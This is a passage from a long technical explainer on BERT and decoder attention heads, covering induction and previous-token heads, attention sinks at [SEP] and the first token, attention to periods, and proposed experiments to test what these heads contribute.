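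The previous-token head matters much later in the text, when "Mrs" appears again, but a picture of that head alone would suggest that it matters for predicting whatever follows "Dursley". A picture of the induction head alone would show attention from the second "Mrs" to "Dursley", but not that the match depends on the word before "Dursley". Elhage and colleagues add that gradients could also fail to reveal this dependence. When a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, the softmax is saturated, and small changes to the key barely affect the weights.

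The induction head's pattern doesn't show how the model produced it, either. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of another mechanism in GPT-2, which adds position vectors to its embeddings as BERT does. An earlier head attends from the second "Mrs" to the first and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one, much like the rotation in the circle example, and attends to "Dursley". This mechanism needs no previous-token head, but the induction head's attention map would look the same.

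### What breaks without it

Olsson and colleagues tested the role of the previous-token step by building it into the model. In their "smeared key" design, each head blends every key with the one before it:

k′ⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

The model learns a value of s between 0 and 1 for each head. An ordinary one-layer model forms no induction heads, and its predictions never improve much with longer context. With smeared keys, one-layer models did predict better with longer context, and deeper models showed this improvement earlier in training. This is good evidence about what the previous-token head provides, because a fixed shift of the keys can replace it.

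Other experiments remove the induction heads. When Olsson and colleagues did this in small models made only of attention layers, almost all of the benefit from a longer context disappeared. They had only correlational evidence for their large models, but researchers have since run removal experiments on larger models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), setting the output of all induction heads to zero reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters stayed above chance but did much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

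Removing attention heads can cause quite specific damage. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish induction heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words or concepts. When they removed the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated word for word.

Removing only the most obvious heads can also mislead. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) disabled the five heads with the strongest induction pattern in several models. In the medium and large versions of GPT-2, this reduced the benefit from repeated text by less than 5%, apparently because other heads compensated.

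### Neighbour heads among 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B

Oskin surveyed all the heads of Mistral-7B on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. He sorted each head's attention into twelve kinds, such as attention to the previous token, to the tokens two to eight back, or to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current word. He left out attention sinks, which are tokens that draw a lot of attention whatever their content. They received 60% of the total attention.

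The previous token received 8.1% of the remaining weight and was the largest of the twelve kinds for 214 heads. But Oskin classed only one head as nearly pure, 18 as mixed and 1,005 as diffuse, and in the median head the largest kind held just 23% of the weight outside the sinks. Calling one of these heads "the previous-token head" would therefore usually leave out most of what it attends to. These figures aren't directly comparable with the count for BERT, which used a threshold of half of all attention and much shorter texts.

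Oskin also compared the matrices of different heads to find heads that read the output of earlier ones. He examined 248 heads whose keys depend on earlier heads' output. For 167 of them, the strongest source was in the first two layers, and those sources gave an average of 49% of their attention to the previous token, compared with 1.8% for heads in general. This fits the connections that Elhage and colleagues found in their small model. Because Oskin did not disable any heads in this survey, it shows likely connections but not their effect on predictions.

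Oskin also tested whether the previous-token heads predict the next word directly, by turning their attention into simple copying rules. The rules added at most 0.08 percentage points to a basic forecaster's agreement with the model. He concludes that such heads gather information for later use. That may well be right, but the test was almost certain to give this result. One of the rules predicts the token after the attended one, which for a previous-token head is the current token.

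### A possible reader for head 3-1

BERT might use a reversed version of the induction circuit. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later a masked token followed by "Dursley". Head 3-1 would copy information about "Dursley" to "Mrs" and to the masked position. A later head could match these two copies and bring "Mrs" to the masked position, helping BERT guess the word.

This is speculation, but a researcher could test it. They could repeat a sequence of random tokens, mask one token in the second copy, and look for a later head that attends from the mask to the matching token in the first copy. They could then subtract head 3-1's output from the input to the later head's queries and keys, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether BERT's guess at the masked token gets worse. The other next-token heads in layers 1 and 2 could supply the same information, so the researcher would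 need to subtract their outputs too.

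## A head that attends to the separator token

Head 8-7 gives most of its attention to [SEP], the separator at the end of each text segment. Its attention map shows lines from almost every word to the two [SEP] tokens, which puts it in Kovaleva and colleagues' vertical class. Clark and colleagues found that more than half of all the attention in layers 6 to 10, in the middle of the model, goes to [SEP]. Most of their segments had 128 tokens, two of which were [SEP], so an even spread would give [SEP] only about 1.6% of the attention.

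It is odd for a head to attend to [SEP], which seems to be one of the least informative tokens in the text. It is the same in every input, and BERT never has to predict it. Clark and colleagues suggest that heads may attend to [SEP] because it and [CLS] are always present and never masked during training, so they are always available.

### A store of context or a way to add nothing

One explanation for the attention to [SEP] is that the token collects information about its segment, which heads like 8-7 then copy to the words. Clark and colleagues favour another explanation, that the attention is a no-op. A head would attend to [SEP] when its function doesn't apply to the current word, and would then add almost nothing to that word's hidden vector.

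If [SEP] stored information about its segment, the heads that update it would have to attend to the segment's words, because attention is the only step in a layer that moves information between positions. Clark and colleagues found that these heads put more than 90% of their weight on [SEP] itself and the other [SEP]. This makes storage less likely but doesn't rule it out. [SEP] could collect information in the first four layers, where it gets less attention, and keep it through the residual connection. The small remaining weight could also bring in more information than its size suggests, if words have much longer transformed vectors than [SEP] does.

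Heads with a known function also seem to attend to [SEP] when that function doesn't apply. In head 8-10, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. The idea that [SEP] stores a summary of the segment doesn't explain this division very well, since a verb could use the summary as much as a noun could. However, Clark and colleagues saw this pattern in examples and didn't count how often it occurs.

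Their remaining evidence comes from gradients. They calculated how strongly BERT's loss on the masked-word task, which measures how badly it predicts the masked words, responds to a small change in each attention weight. From layer 5 on, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, the loss hardly responds to the weights on [SEP]. The formula for a head's output, yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), shows what this measures. If gᵢ is the gradient of the loss L with respect to yᵢ, then

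∂L/∂αᵢⱼ = gᵢ · f(xⱼ)

The result is small if the transformed vector of [SEP] is short, or if it points in a direction that does not affect the loss. Either way, the vector that [SEP] itself adds has little effect on the prediction.

Clark and colleagues conclude that attending more or less to [SEP] doesn't substantially change BERT's outputs. That holds only if the other weights stay the same, and in a real head they can't, because the weights sum to 1. Moving a small weight ε from [SEP] to word k changes the head's output by

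ε (f(xₖ) − f(x_SEP))

If the vector for [SEP] is close to zero, this is approximately εf(xₖ), a change that may matter a lot. When Guan and colleagues evened out the weights of the heads in BERT-large that focus on special tokens, accuracy fell sharply. The no-op explanation fits this result, since heads that had been adding almost nothing would now add an average of the whole text to every position. The drop would also fit the idea that [SEP] stores information, because evening out the weights would largely cut these heads off from that information.

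### Large weights on short vectors

A large weight on [SEP] produces a no-op only if the vector that [SEP] adds is also short. Kobayashi and colleagues checked this by measuring the length (or norm) of αf(x), a method they call norm-based analysis.

Suppose a head gives [SEP] a weight of 0.80 and a noun a weight of 0.10, and their transformed vectors have lengths of 0.2 and 4. [SEP] contributes 0.80 × 0.2 = 0.16 and the noun contributes 0.10 × 4 = 0.40, so the noun contributes two and a half times as much with an eighth of the weight. If the other words share the remaining 0.10 and their vectors also have a length of 4, they add at most 0.40, and the head's output is at most 0.96 long. The noun alone would contribute 3.2 if it had the weight of 0.80, so this head is nearly, but not completely, idle.

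Kobayashi and colleagues used 992 of the Wikipedia segments that Clark and colleagues prepared. For [SEP], they compared the weight α with the length of f(x) in about 35 million cases, one for each combination of a head, an updated position and a [SEP] token. The rank correlation was −0.69, so the vector f(x) for [SEP] tends to be shorter when α is larger. The correlation was −0.34 for [CLS] and only −0.06 for ordinary words.

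The two factors can be negatively correlated without cancelling out. If the weight rose from 0.1 to 0.8 while the length fell from 4 to 3, the ranks would be perfectly opposed, but the contribution would still grow from 0.4 to 2.4. The average length of αf(x) is better evidence. Kobayashi and colleagues found that it is generally small for [SEP], even in the layers where the average weight is very large.

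Common tokens tend to have shorter vectors than rare ones. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked all tokens by their frequency in BERT's training data, with rank 1 for the most frequent. This rank has a correlation of 0.75 with the length of f(x), but almost no correlation with the attention weight (0.06). [SEP] is the 28th most frequent token, so its vectors may be short partly for the same reason as those of other common tokens. It differs from them in combining short vectors with very large weights.

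### Does [SEP] store context after all?

Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020) came to the opposite conclusion in *Telling BERT's Full Story*. They concluded that BERT uses [SEP] "to store general context", and that a head attending to [SEP] in the middle layers is collecting information from the whole text. They used Hidden Token Attribution, which estimates from gradients what share of a head's output comes from each token of the original input, and compared the resulting attribution maps with attention maps for individual examples. They used 1,800 inputs of at most 64 tokens, because in longer texts different attention weights can give the same output. For heads that attend mostly to [SEP] and [CLS], the attribution was spread over the words of the text.

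The attribution shares can't support this, because they always sum to 1. They show where a contribution comes from but not how large it is. If the gradients for three input words have lengths of 3, 2 and 5, the shares are 30%, 20% and 50%. The shares would be the same if all three gradients were a thousand times smaller. The shares for a head that adds almost nothing therefore still sum to 1, as they do for a head that adds a great deal.

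The method also doesn't account for how short the vectors for [SEP] are. If we hold the attention weights fixed, the gradient of a head's output (before the output matrix) with respect to the hidden vector xⱼ is αᵢⱼWⱽ. This expression includes the attention weight but not the vector that position j adds, so a [SEP] token with a large weight gets a high score even if it adds a vector of length zero.

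Pascual and colleagues may still be right that the hidden vector at [SEP] contains information about the text. It would be surprising if it contained none after several layers of mixing. But a head's value matrix may discard that information, and later layers may not use whatever remains.

A researcher could test this directly by keeping all the attention weights, replacing f(x) for [SEP] in each head with its average over many texts, and measuring how much worse BERT predicts masked words. The predictions should get worse if the heads retrieve information about the text from [SEP], because the average contains nothing about the current text, but they should hardly change if the attention is a no-op. The test would also cover vectors that are long but identical in every text. Length alone can't settle that case, because such a vector adds something to each position but nothing about the words.

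Without such a test, the no-op explanation is better supported, because the gradient check and the norm-based analysis both account for the size of the contribution and show that it is small.

### Why the weight has to go somewhere

A head that has no useful information to add can't lower all its attention weights by lowering every score, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If every score in a text of 128 tokens is −50, every token still gets a weight of 1/128. The head then adds the average of all the transformed vectors, as a broad head like 1-1 does.

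To add almost nothing, the head needs a token with a short transformed vector and a score far above the others. Suppose the two [SEP] tokens receive 99% of the weight in a text of 128 tokens. Each gets 0.495, and the other 126 tokens share the remaining 0.01 equally. Each [SEP] then has about 6,200 times the weight of any other token, which requires a score ln 6,200 = 8.7 higher. Raising the [SEP] share to 99.9% requires a gap of about 11, and each further tenfold reduction in the other tokens' share adds another 2.3. The other tokens' weights never reach zero, however large the gap is.

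[SEP] suits this role because it is in every text and doesn't have to carry the meaning of any particular word, so training can make its transformed vector short without losing anything. If a head shortened the vector of an ordinary word in the same way, it could no longer copy that word when needed.

### BERT with a way to switch heads off

If heads attend to [SEP] because softmax can't output zeros, changing the softmax should change that behaviour. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) tried this on BERT in *Quantizable Transformers*. Their practical problem was that BERT stops working properly when engineers store its internal numbers in 8 bits to save memory and energy. Eight bits allow only 256 values, so if the numbers run from −735 to 735, neighbouring values are nearly 6 apart and most of the ordinary small numbers round to zero.

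Bondarenko and colleagues looked for the source of the extreme values in a fine-tuned BERT-base by counting every value more than six standard deviations from the mean in the feed-forward outputs of layers 10 and 11. More than 97% of these outliers were at [SEP], periods or commas, and they occurred in only a few of the 768 dimensions.

In their explanation, a head that adds nothing needs a very large gap between the score of [SEP] and the other scores. Layer normalisation rescales the numbers that the head receives, so the feed-forward block in the layer before has to produce extreme numbers at [SEP] for them to stand out afterwards. Because softmax never reaches zero, training keeps widening the gap, and the outliers keep growing.

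To support this, they examined head 3, which they linked to the dimension with the most outliers. The head often gives nearly all its attention weight to [SEP] and similar tokens, whose value vectors are small, so the product of the weights and values is close to zero. In other examples it gives some weight to ordinary words and updates only certain positions. The link between the dimension and the head is doubtful, because every head computes its queries, keys and values from all 768 dimensions. But the pattern in head 3 is what the no-op explanation predicts, whether or not the head is linked to that dimension.

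Bondarenko and colleagues then trained new BERT-base models from scratch with two changes to attention, each tried separately. Clipped softmax stretches the weights slightly and cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

α′ = clip((ζ − γ)α + γ, 0, 1)

With γ = −0.03 and ζ = 1, a weight of 0.80 becomes 0.794, and any weight below about 0.029 becomes exactly zero. Gated attention keeps the normal softmax but multiplies a head's output at each position by a number between 0 and 1, so a number close to 0 nearly switches the head off at that position. A very small added network computes this number from the hidden vector.

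The table shows how well the models predict masked words. Perplexity is lower for better predictions.

| Attention function | Perplexity | Largest value in attention outputs | Perplexity with 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 4.49 | 735 | 1,294 |
| Clipped at one only (ζ = 1.03) | 4.49 | 741 | 1,469 |
| Clipped at zero only (γ = −0.03) | 4.41 | 20 | 4.55 |
| Gated attention | 4.45 | 39 | 4.65 |

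Letting weights reach exactly one made no difference, but letting them reach zero removed almost all the extreme values. This is good evidence that BERT produces those values because softmax can't output zeros. Both changes also improved ordinary predictions slightly. Bondarenko and colleagues suggest that the models learn no-ops more easily this way, but they are cautious about the improvement because it didn't appear in every setting.

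In the clipped version, a broad head that spreads its attention evenly over 128 tokens outputs nothing, because each weight is 0.008, far below the cut-off. The model therefore can't average a whole 128-token text in a single head, though its predictions were no worse. A clipped head can also be idle without attending to [SEP], by spreading its attention instead.

These results support the general explanation much more strongly than the 2019 evidence did, which consisted of attention maps and one gradient check. They don't show what head 8-7 does in the original BERT, because the experiments compare newly trained models and head numbers don't carry over between training runs.

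The same paper also tests a vision encoder, where the outliers and the attention gather on uninformative background patches, and both changes helped. In the decoder OPT, gated attention worked well, but clipped softmax worsened the 8-bit perplexity from 21.2 to 37.2. Bondarenko and colleagues had no explanation for this.

### Attention sinks across different models

Researchers now call a token like [SEP] an attention sink. The term comes from work on decoders, where the first token of the text usually receives most of the attention. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 studies of sinks, covering both encoders and decoders. It lists [SEP] and [CLS] as the typical sinks in BERT and in RoBERTa, a later encoder with a similar design.

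Su and colleagues count a token as a sink only if it receives a large attention weight and carries little information for the task. This definition is reasonable, but it means that calling [SEP] a sink already assumes an answer to whether it stores context. Their survey is not quite consistent about this, describing BERT's special tokens as "global semantic aggregators" and soon afterwards as non-semantic tokens that take up surplus attention.

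Some of the definitions in this literature also don't suit BERT. Under one definition in the survey, a token is a sink if it receives more than τ times the average total attention per token, with τ set to 1,000, for example. The attention weights from each position sum to 1, so the average total is 1 and the maximum is the number of tokens in the text. If the two [SEP] tokens in a text of 128 tokens share half of the attention equally, each receives 32 times the average, which is a lot for BERT but far below the threshold.

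Recent decoders already include remedies similar to those Bondarenko and colleagues tried. Su and colleagues report that Qwen3-Next uses gated attention, and that GPT-OSS and MiMo-V2-Flash use a learned bias that absorbs surplus attention.

The next three studies, also from 2026, are about decoders or models with the same left-to-right attention. Results that depend only on softmax may also apply to BERT, but none of the studies tested an encoder.

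### A task that requires a sink

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that some tasks can't be done without a sink. The proof uses a task in which each sequence starts with a fixed token that has no content, followed by tokens with random content, one of which carries a trigger mark. At the trigger, the model has to output the average of all the tokens after the first, up to and including the trigger. Everywhere else it has to output zero.

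At an ordinary position, the head's output must be zero, but its attention weights must still sum to 1. If the head puts weight on a token with content, the vector it copies from that token must therefore be close to zero. But the head uses the same value matrix at every position, so it would also copy almost nothing from such tokens at the trigger, where it must compute their average. The weight therefore has to go on the first token, whose content is never needed.

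Ran-Milo shows that as the error of a single-layer model approaches zero, its attention weight on the first token must approach 1 at every position except the trigger. For models with several layers, the proof guarantees a sink only at some position in at least one layer. The result depends on the weights having a fixed total. A model that replaces softmax with ReLU, which turns negative scores into zeros and doesn't make the weights sum to 1, can solve the task perfectly with no attention to the first token. In experiments, small models trained with softmax put nearly all their weight on the first token at non-trigger positions, while those trained with ReLU put almost none there.

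The task resembles what Clark and colleagues describe in head 8-10, which attends to a verb in some cases and to [SEP] in the rest. Similar heads exist in large decoders. Ran-Milo cites one in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token, and one in Llama 2-7B that is active on computer code but not on Wikipedia text.

However, the proof doesn't cover BERT, because it assumes that each position attends only to the tokens before it and that each layer has a single head. In BERT, two heads in the same layer could in principle add opposite vectors that cancel, which would leave a position unchanged without any sink. The proof also concerns a model that gets arbitrarily close to zero error, while BERT could tolerate some noise at idle positions.

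### How GPT-2 produces its sink

A proof that a sink is necessary doesn't show how a model directs attention to it. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, worked this out for the smallest GPT-2, a decoder with 124 million parameters. Its queries include a learned bias b, a fixed vector that the head adds whatever the input is. The score for position j when updating position i therefore has two parts (leaving out the usual division):

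sᵢⱼ = (xᵢWᑫ) · kⱼ + b · kⱼ

Here Wᑫ is the query matrix and kⱼ is the key at j. The second part doesn't depend on i, so it raises or lowers the score of position j by the same amount for every position the head updates. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that in most of the deeper layers this part is much larger for the first position than for any other. The cause is the position vector that GPT-2 adds to the first token. The first feed-forward block turns this vector into one with extreme values in three dimensions, and the key matrices turn those values into keys that match the query bias.

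They tested each step by changing the model and measuring how much attention the first token gets from the second half of a 40-token text, averaged over layers 4 to 11.

| Change to GPT-2 | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Set the query biases to zero | 25.1% |
| Replace the first position vector with the second | 1.7% |
| Set the first token's own embedding to zero | 56.1% |
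| Disconnect the three extreme dimensions from the keys | 36.7% |
| Disconnect three random dimensions from the keys | 56.3% |

The sink in GPT-2 therefore depends on position and not on which word comes first. BERT can't work in quite the same way, because the position of [SEP] changes with the length of the segments. It does have query biases, though, and Bondarenko and colleagues found extreme values at its [SEP] tokens. Calculating b · kⱼ for every token in head 8-7 would be easy and would show whether [SEP] stands out. If it does, most of the head's attention to [SEP] may not depend on the word it is updating.

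Even a positive result wouldn't show that all sinks form this way. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that sinks also form in other models that lack query biases, feed-forward blocks or position vectors. They also stress that they explain how the sink forms in GPT-2, not what it is good for.

### Removing sink heads

If a head that attends to a sink adds almost nothing, removing it should do little harm. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* on three decoder families, Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen3. They scored each head by the average attention weight it gives to the first token, then removed heads by zeroing their part of the output matrix.

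Removing a single high-scoring head hardly affected accuracy on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, while removing a low-scoring head sometimes affected it more. Sok and colleagues then removed many high-scoring heads at once without retraining. At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, average accuracy on eight question-answering tests fell only from 64.8% to 64.1% for Gemma-3-4B and from 64.9% to 64.3% for Qwen3-4B. These results fit the no-op explanation well, and unlike attention maps, they show directly how much the heads affect accuracy.

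At 25% pruning, Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy fell only from 67.3% to 63.1%, but its MMLU score fell from 65.3% to 52.4% and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.71 to 20.55. A rival method that selects components by their weights and activations raised perplexity only to 10.75, although it did worse on the tests. Some of the heads that Sok and colleagues removed from Llama were clearly not idle, at least when the model was predicting ordinary text.

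One possible reason is that the scores come from MMLU questions. A head that is idle on exam questions can be active on encyclopedia articles, just as the head in Llama 2-7B is idle on Wikipedia and active on code. Clark and colleagues measured BERT's attention on Wikipedia paragraphs, so they could have missed a function that head 8-7 rarely performs on such text.

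## A head that attends to periods

Clark and colleagues use head 11-6 as their example of attention to periods. In a picture of its attention, lines from words all over the text converge on the periods. The head is in the second-to-last layer, which is typical, since BERT's early heads tend to attend to [CLS], its middle heads to [SEP], and its deep heads to periods and commas.

The pattern is less extreme than attention to [SEP], because periods and commas are far more common. Kobayashi and colleagues' counts for the same Wikipedia segments imply about ten periods and commas per segment, or roughly 8% of the tokens. A head that puts half of its weight on them therefore gives them six times an even share, compared with about 30 times for the two [SEP] tokens.

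Head 11-6 may attend to periods in order to add almost nothing, as head 8-7 seems to do with [SEP]. But a period also ends a particular sentence, and its hidden vector could collect that sentence's content, so the head might instead be passing that content to other positions.

### Whether frequency explains the attention

Clark and colleagues suggest that periods and commas, the most common tokens in the data after "the", act like the special tokens because they are nearly always present. Unlike [SEP], a period can disappear during training, since the masked-word task replaces about 12% of ordinary tokens with the mask token. But with ten or so punctuation marks in a segment, some will almost certainly remain.

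This explains why a head can usually find a period, but not why it attends to the period rather than to "the", which is even more common. Frequency alone doesn't seem to attract attention. When Kobayashi and colleagues left out the special tokens, periods and commas, the correlation between frequency rank and attention weight rose from 0.06 to 0.28, so among ordinary words, the rarer ones get slightly more attention.

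### Small contributions, for more than one possible reason

The norm-based analysis by Kobayashi and colleagues supports the view that periods serve as a resting place for attention. They found that periods and commas generally contribute little to the heads' outputs despite their large attention weights. Heads that give them large weights tend to have short transformed vectors for them, as with [SEP].

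Punctuation is far from a complete match with [SEP]. Over about 183 million cases, the rank correlation between the weight on a period or comma and the length of f(x) is −0.25, compared with −0.69 for [SEP]. The weaker correlation could arise if some heads attend to punctuation without copying much from it, while others do copy something. The correlation also combines periods with commas, so it can't show whether marks that end sentences behave differently from those that don't.

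Periods and commas may also have short transformed vectors f(x) simply because they are common. They are the second and third most frequent tokens in BERT's training data, and frequent tokens tend to have shorter vectors. The correlation between frequency rank and the length of f(x) only falls from 0.75 to 0.69 when special tokens, periods and commas are excluded, so it doesn't come just from the tokens that heads might use to stay idle. BERT would probably give periods short vectors even if no head used them that way.

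The hidden vector at a period can hold a lot of information even when its transformed vector is short. Kobayashi and colleagues found that hidden vectors vary only about half as much in length as transformed vectors, and they attribute most of the variation in f(x) to the head's matrices. A period's hidden vector can therefore be of normal length and contain information that one head's matrices shrink and another's let through.

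### What [CLS] attends to in the last layer

In a fine-tuned BERT, the output layer uses only the final vector of [CLS], so the last layer is a natural place to look for a head that reads a sentence summary. Kovaleva and colleagues checked which tokens [CLS] attends to in that layer in their seven fine-tuned models. In four of them, [SEP] gets the most attention. In the other three, fine-tuned for STS-B (rating how similar two sentences are), RTE (deciding whether one text follows from another) and QNLI (deciding whether a sentence answers a question), manual inspection showed that punctuation gets the most.

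All three tasks compare two texts, so [CLS] could be collecting a summary of each from its last period. That wouldn't explain why [CLS] attends most to [SEP] in the models for MRPC, QQP and MNLI, which also compare two texts. The amount of training data doesn't explain the difference either, since MRPC, with 5,800 examples, falls between RTE (2,700) and STS-B (8,600). Kovaleva and colleagues consider punctuation "in a sense similar to [SEP]", which fits the resting-place reading, but they didn't test whether attention to either one affects the predictions.

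### Reading a sentence back from its period

Researchers have since tested the carrier idea more directly, mostly in decoders. One approach is to take the hidden vector at a period and measure how much of the preceding text another model can recover from it.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether the vector at a period can be used to recover the sentence before it in seven open decoders, including GPT-2-XL and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a separate six-layer model to write out the sentence from that vector, and counted only exact reproductions as correct. It was always correct for sentences like "The spy helped the poet". Accuracy was typically above 85% for lists of three to five nouns and above 50% for sentences with more complex grammar. The recovered information includes word order, because exact reproduction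 required distinguishing "The captain helped the baker" from "The baker helped the captain".

The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. With 80 nouns and 16 verbs, there are only about 100,000 possible simple sentences, and each vector has at least 1,600 numbers to distinguish them. The score was also perfect at every layer tested, including the first. If one layer of attention is enough to put a short sentence into the period's vector, finding it there is little evidence that the model uses it. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that this experiment doesn't show whether the decoders themselves use the information.

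Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, made a similar test on every kind of token, not just periods. They combined one token's hidden vectors from all layers and trained a copy of the original model to reconstruct the preceding text from the result. Their score is

Cᵢ = −log P(w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁ | eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the combined vector for token i and w₁ to wᵢ₋₁ are the tokens before it. A low score means that the vector makes the earlier text easy to reconstruct. On Wikipedia passages, determiners such as "the" and punctuation had the lowest average scores in models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, while nouns had some of the highest. Periods are therefore not unusual in this respect. A plausible reason is that a noun's vector has to represent the noun's own meaning, which leaves less room for the context.

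### Deleting punctuation from the text

Razzhigaev and colleagues then deleted different kinds of token from the input and measured the accuracy of four models on two tests. Deleting punctuation lowered accuracy on MMLU by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points. It lowered accuracy more on BABILong, which scatters a few relevant facts through up to 4,000 tokens of other text.

| Model | Original text | No punctuation | No stop words | Only what GPT-4o judged safe to delete |
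|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.0% | 37.7% | 33.4% | 38.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.3% | 32.2% | 32.4% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.8% | 35.9% | 33.1% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.6% | 33.3% | 32.6% | 30.8% |

Stop words are common function words such as "the" and "and". For the last column, GPT-4o removed stop words and punctuation only where it judged that the meaning would stay the same. Razzhigaev and colleagues take the losses as a sign that models store context in these tokens.

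The experiment can't really show that. Deleting a period removes whatever its hidden vector would have carried, but it also removes the sentence boundary and leaves text of a kind that was rare in the model's training data. A model that stored nothing at periods could still do worse without them. The careful deletions also hurt Mistral and Qwen more than deleting all the punctuation did, which suggests that GPT-4o removed something useful or that the differences are partly noise.

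### Keeping the separators and hiding the rest

A better test leaves the text unchanged and restricts what later tokens can attend to. In *SepLLM*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2024) noticed that Llama-3-8B gives large attention weights to periods, commas and line breaks, and inferred that these tokens hold condensed versions of the text segments before them. The attention weights alone don't justify this inference, as [SEP] shows, but the researchers also tested it by letting each token attend only to the first three tokens of the text, the 256 nearest tokens and all earlier separators. They compared this with two alternatives that keep a similar number of tokens, and didn't retrain the model for any of the three.

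| What each token can attend to, besides the first three tokens | Keys and values kept (GSM8K) | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything before it | 100% | 78% | 65.7% |
| The nearest 256 tokens and all separators | 47% | 77% | 64.7% |
| The nearest 380 tokens | 48% | 71% | 63.4% |
| The nearest 256 tokens and every fourth token before them | 49% | 73% | 62.9% |

GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. The last row matters most because it shows that separators are more useful than the same number of tokens picked at regular intervals.

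These scores are not conclusive. Each mathematics prompt includes eight worked examples, and the 256 nearest tokens make up roughly a quarter of the text, so they probably include the whole current problem. The separators may then only need to convey what the worked examples look like. Separators could also matter as attention sinks. If a head usually attends to them, hiding them shifts its attention to other tokens and disturbs its output, even if the separators hold no content.

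Another test by Chen and colleagues addresses both doubts. They hid a single fact in a long text and asked the model to retrieve it. The restricted model usually succeeded, although it could no longer attend to the words of the fact, only to any separators in or after it. Without the separators, the model failed. A sink with no content couldn't supply the fact, so at least some of the fact must have reached the answer through the separators.

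Chen and colleagues also trained small models with the restriction in place from the start. The results show that a model can learn to summarise segments in the separators when it has no other way to access distant information, but they don't show that an ordinary model does this.

### Swapping the vector at a period

The most direct evidence comes from changing the period's hidden vector while the model runs. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, did this with three decoders: the smallest GPT-2, a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion. They first fine-tuned each one to answer "true", "false" or "unknown" to questions about short lists of facts and rules, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?"

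One experiment set hidden vectors to zero after a given layer. In the last five of GPT-2's twelve layers, accuracy stayed high when every vector was zeroed except those of the periods and the question mark, and collapsed when only those were zeroed. The same pattern appeared in just one layer of DeepSeek and in none of Gemma's.

Most of the GPT-2 result comes from the question mark, which was sufficient by itself in all five of those layers. The question mark ends the prompt, and a decoder normally computes its answer at the last token, so finding the information there is unsurprising. Periods were necessary in the first five layers, but not sufficient. Zeroing is also a crude change, because the next layer never normally receives anything like a vector of zeros.

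Chauhan and colleagues avoided this problem by swapping vectors between two prompts, one beginning "Dave is nice." and the other "Ben is purple." They replaced the vector at the first period of one prompt with its counterpart from the other. They then asked about the other prompt's sentence, for example "Is Ben purple?", and counted how often the answer matched it. In DeepSeek, the rate was just above 20% in most layers but about 60% in the fifth. GPT-2's rate also peaked in the fifth layer, while the swap had almost no effect on Gemma.

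When Chauhan and colleagues instead swapped the whole first sentence except its period, the effect was strong in the earliest layers and had dropped by about the same point. They suggest that the first few layers move the sentence's content to its period. This fits the results for GPT-2 and DeepSeek well, but the three models differed, so the same may not be true of BERT.

### Why BERT may use periods differently

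McCoy and colleagues point out that the period is the first position in a decoder that can combine the whole sentence, because each position draws only on the text before it. Later tokens can then reuse that combination instead of recomputing it. BERT attends in both directions, so any token could hold such a summary, and the next-sentence task makes [CLS] an especially likely place for one.

The training tasks differ too. At a period, a decoder has to predict how the next sentence begins, which depends on the preceding text. BERT makes a prediction at a period only when the training program picks that token, and then it only has to identify the token as a period. Training therefore rewards BERT much less for collecting the sentence's content there, although BERT could still do so.

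### A swap that would test BERT

A similar swap would work on BERT. Take the text "Maria lost her keys. She found the keys in the car.", mask the second "keys", and prepare a second version with "phone" in both places. After a chosen layer, replace the vector at the first period with the one from the "phone" version and let BERT finish its prediction. If d is the log probability of "phone" minus that of "keys" at the masked position, the share of the difference that the period carries is

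R = (d_swap − d_keys) / (d_phone − d_keys)

where d_keys and d_phone come from the two unchanged runs. Suppose they are −4 and 4. If the swap raises d from −4 to −3.2, then R is 0.1, and the period carries a tenth of the difference. An R close to zero in every layer and over many such pairs would favour the resting-place reading.

It wouldn't be quite conclusive, because BERT can still attend directly to "keys" in the first sentence and so might not use a summary that it would otherwise use. A second run could prevent this by letting the second sentence attend to no token in the first except its period, much as SepLLM does. To test head 11-6, a researcher would swap f(x) for the period in that head alone. If R is large for the full swap but near zero for this one, heads other than 11-6 use the period's content.

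Clark, Kovaleva, Kobayashi and their colleagues didn't try such a swap in their studies of BERT, and Chauhan and colleagues tried theirs only on decoders.

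## A head that links objects to their verbs, and whether BERT uses it

In head 8-10, direct objects attend to their verbs. For "The chef burned the loaf", a diagram of the head's attention shows a thick line from "loaf" to "burned". The pattern isn't tied to a fixed position or token, because the verb and its distance from the object vary between sentences. Clark and colleagues found that the head picks out the verb very reliably, but the evidence on whether BERT's predictions depend on the head is much more mixed.

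### Scoring a head as if it were a parser

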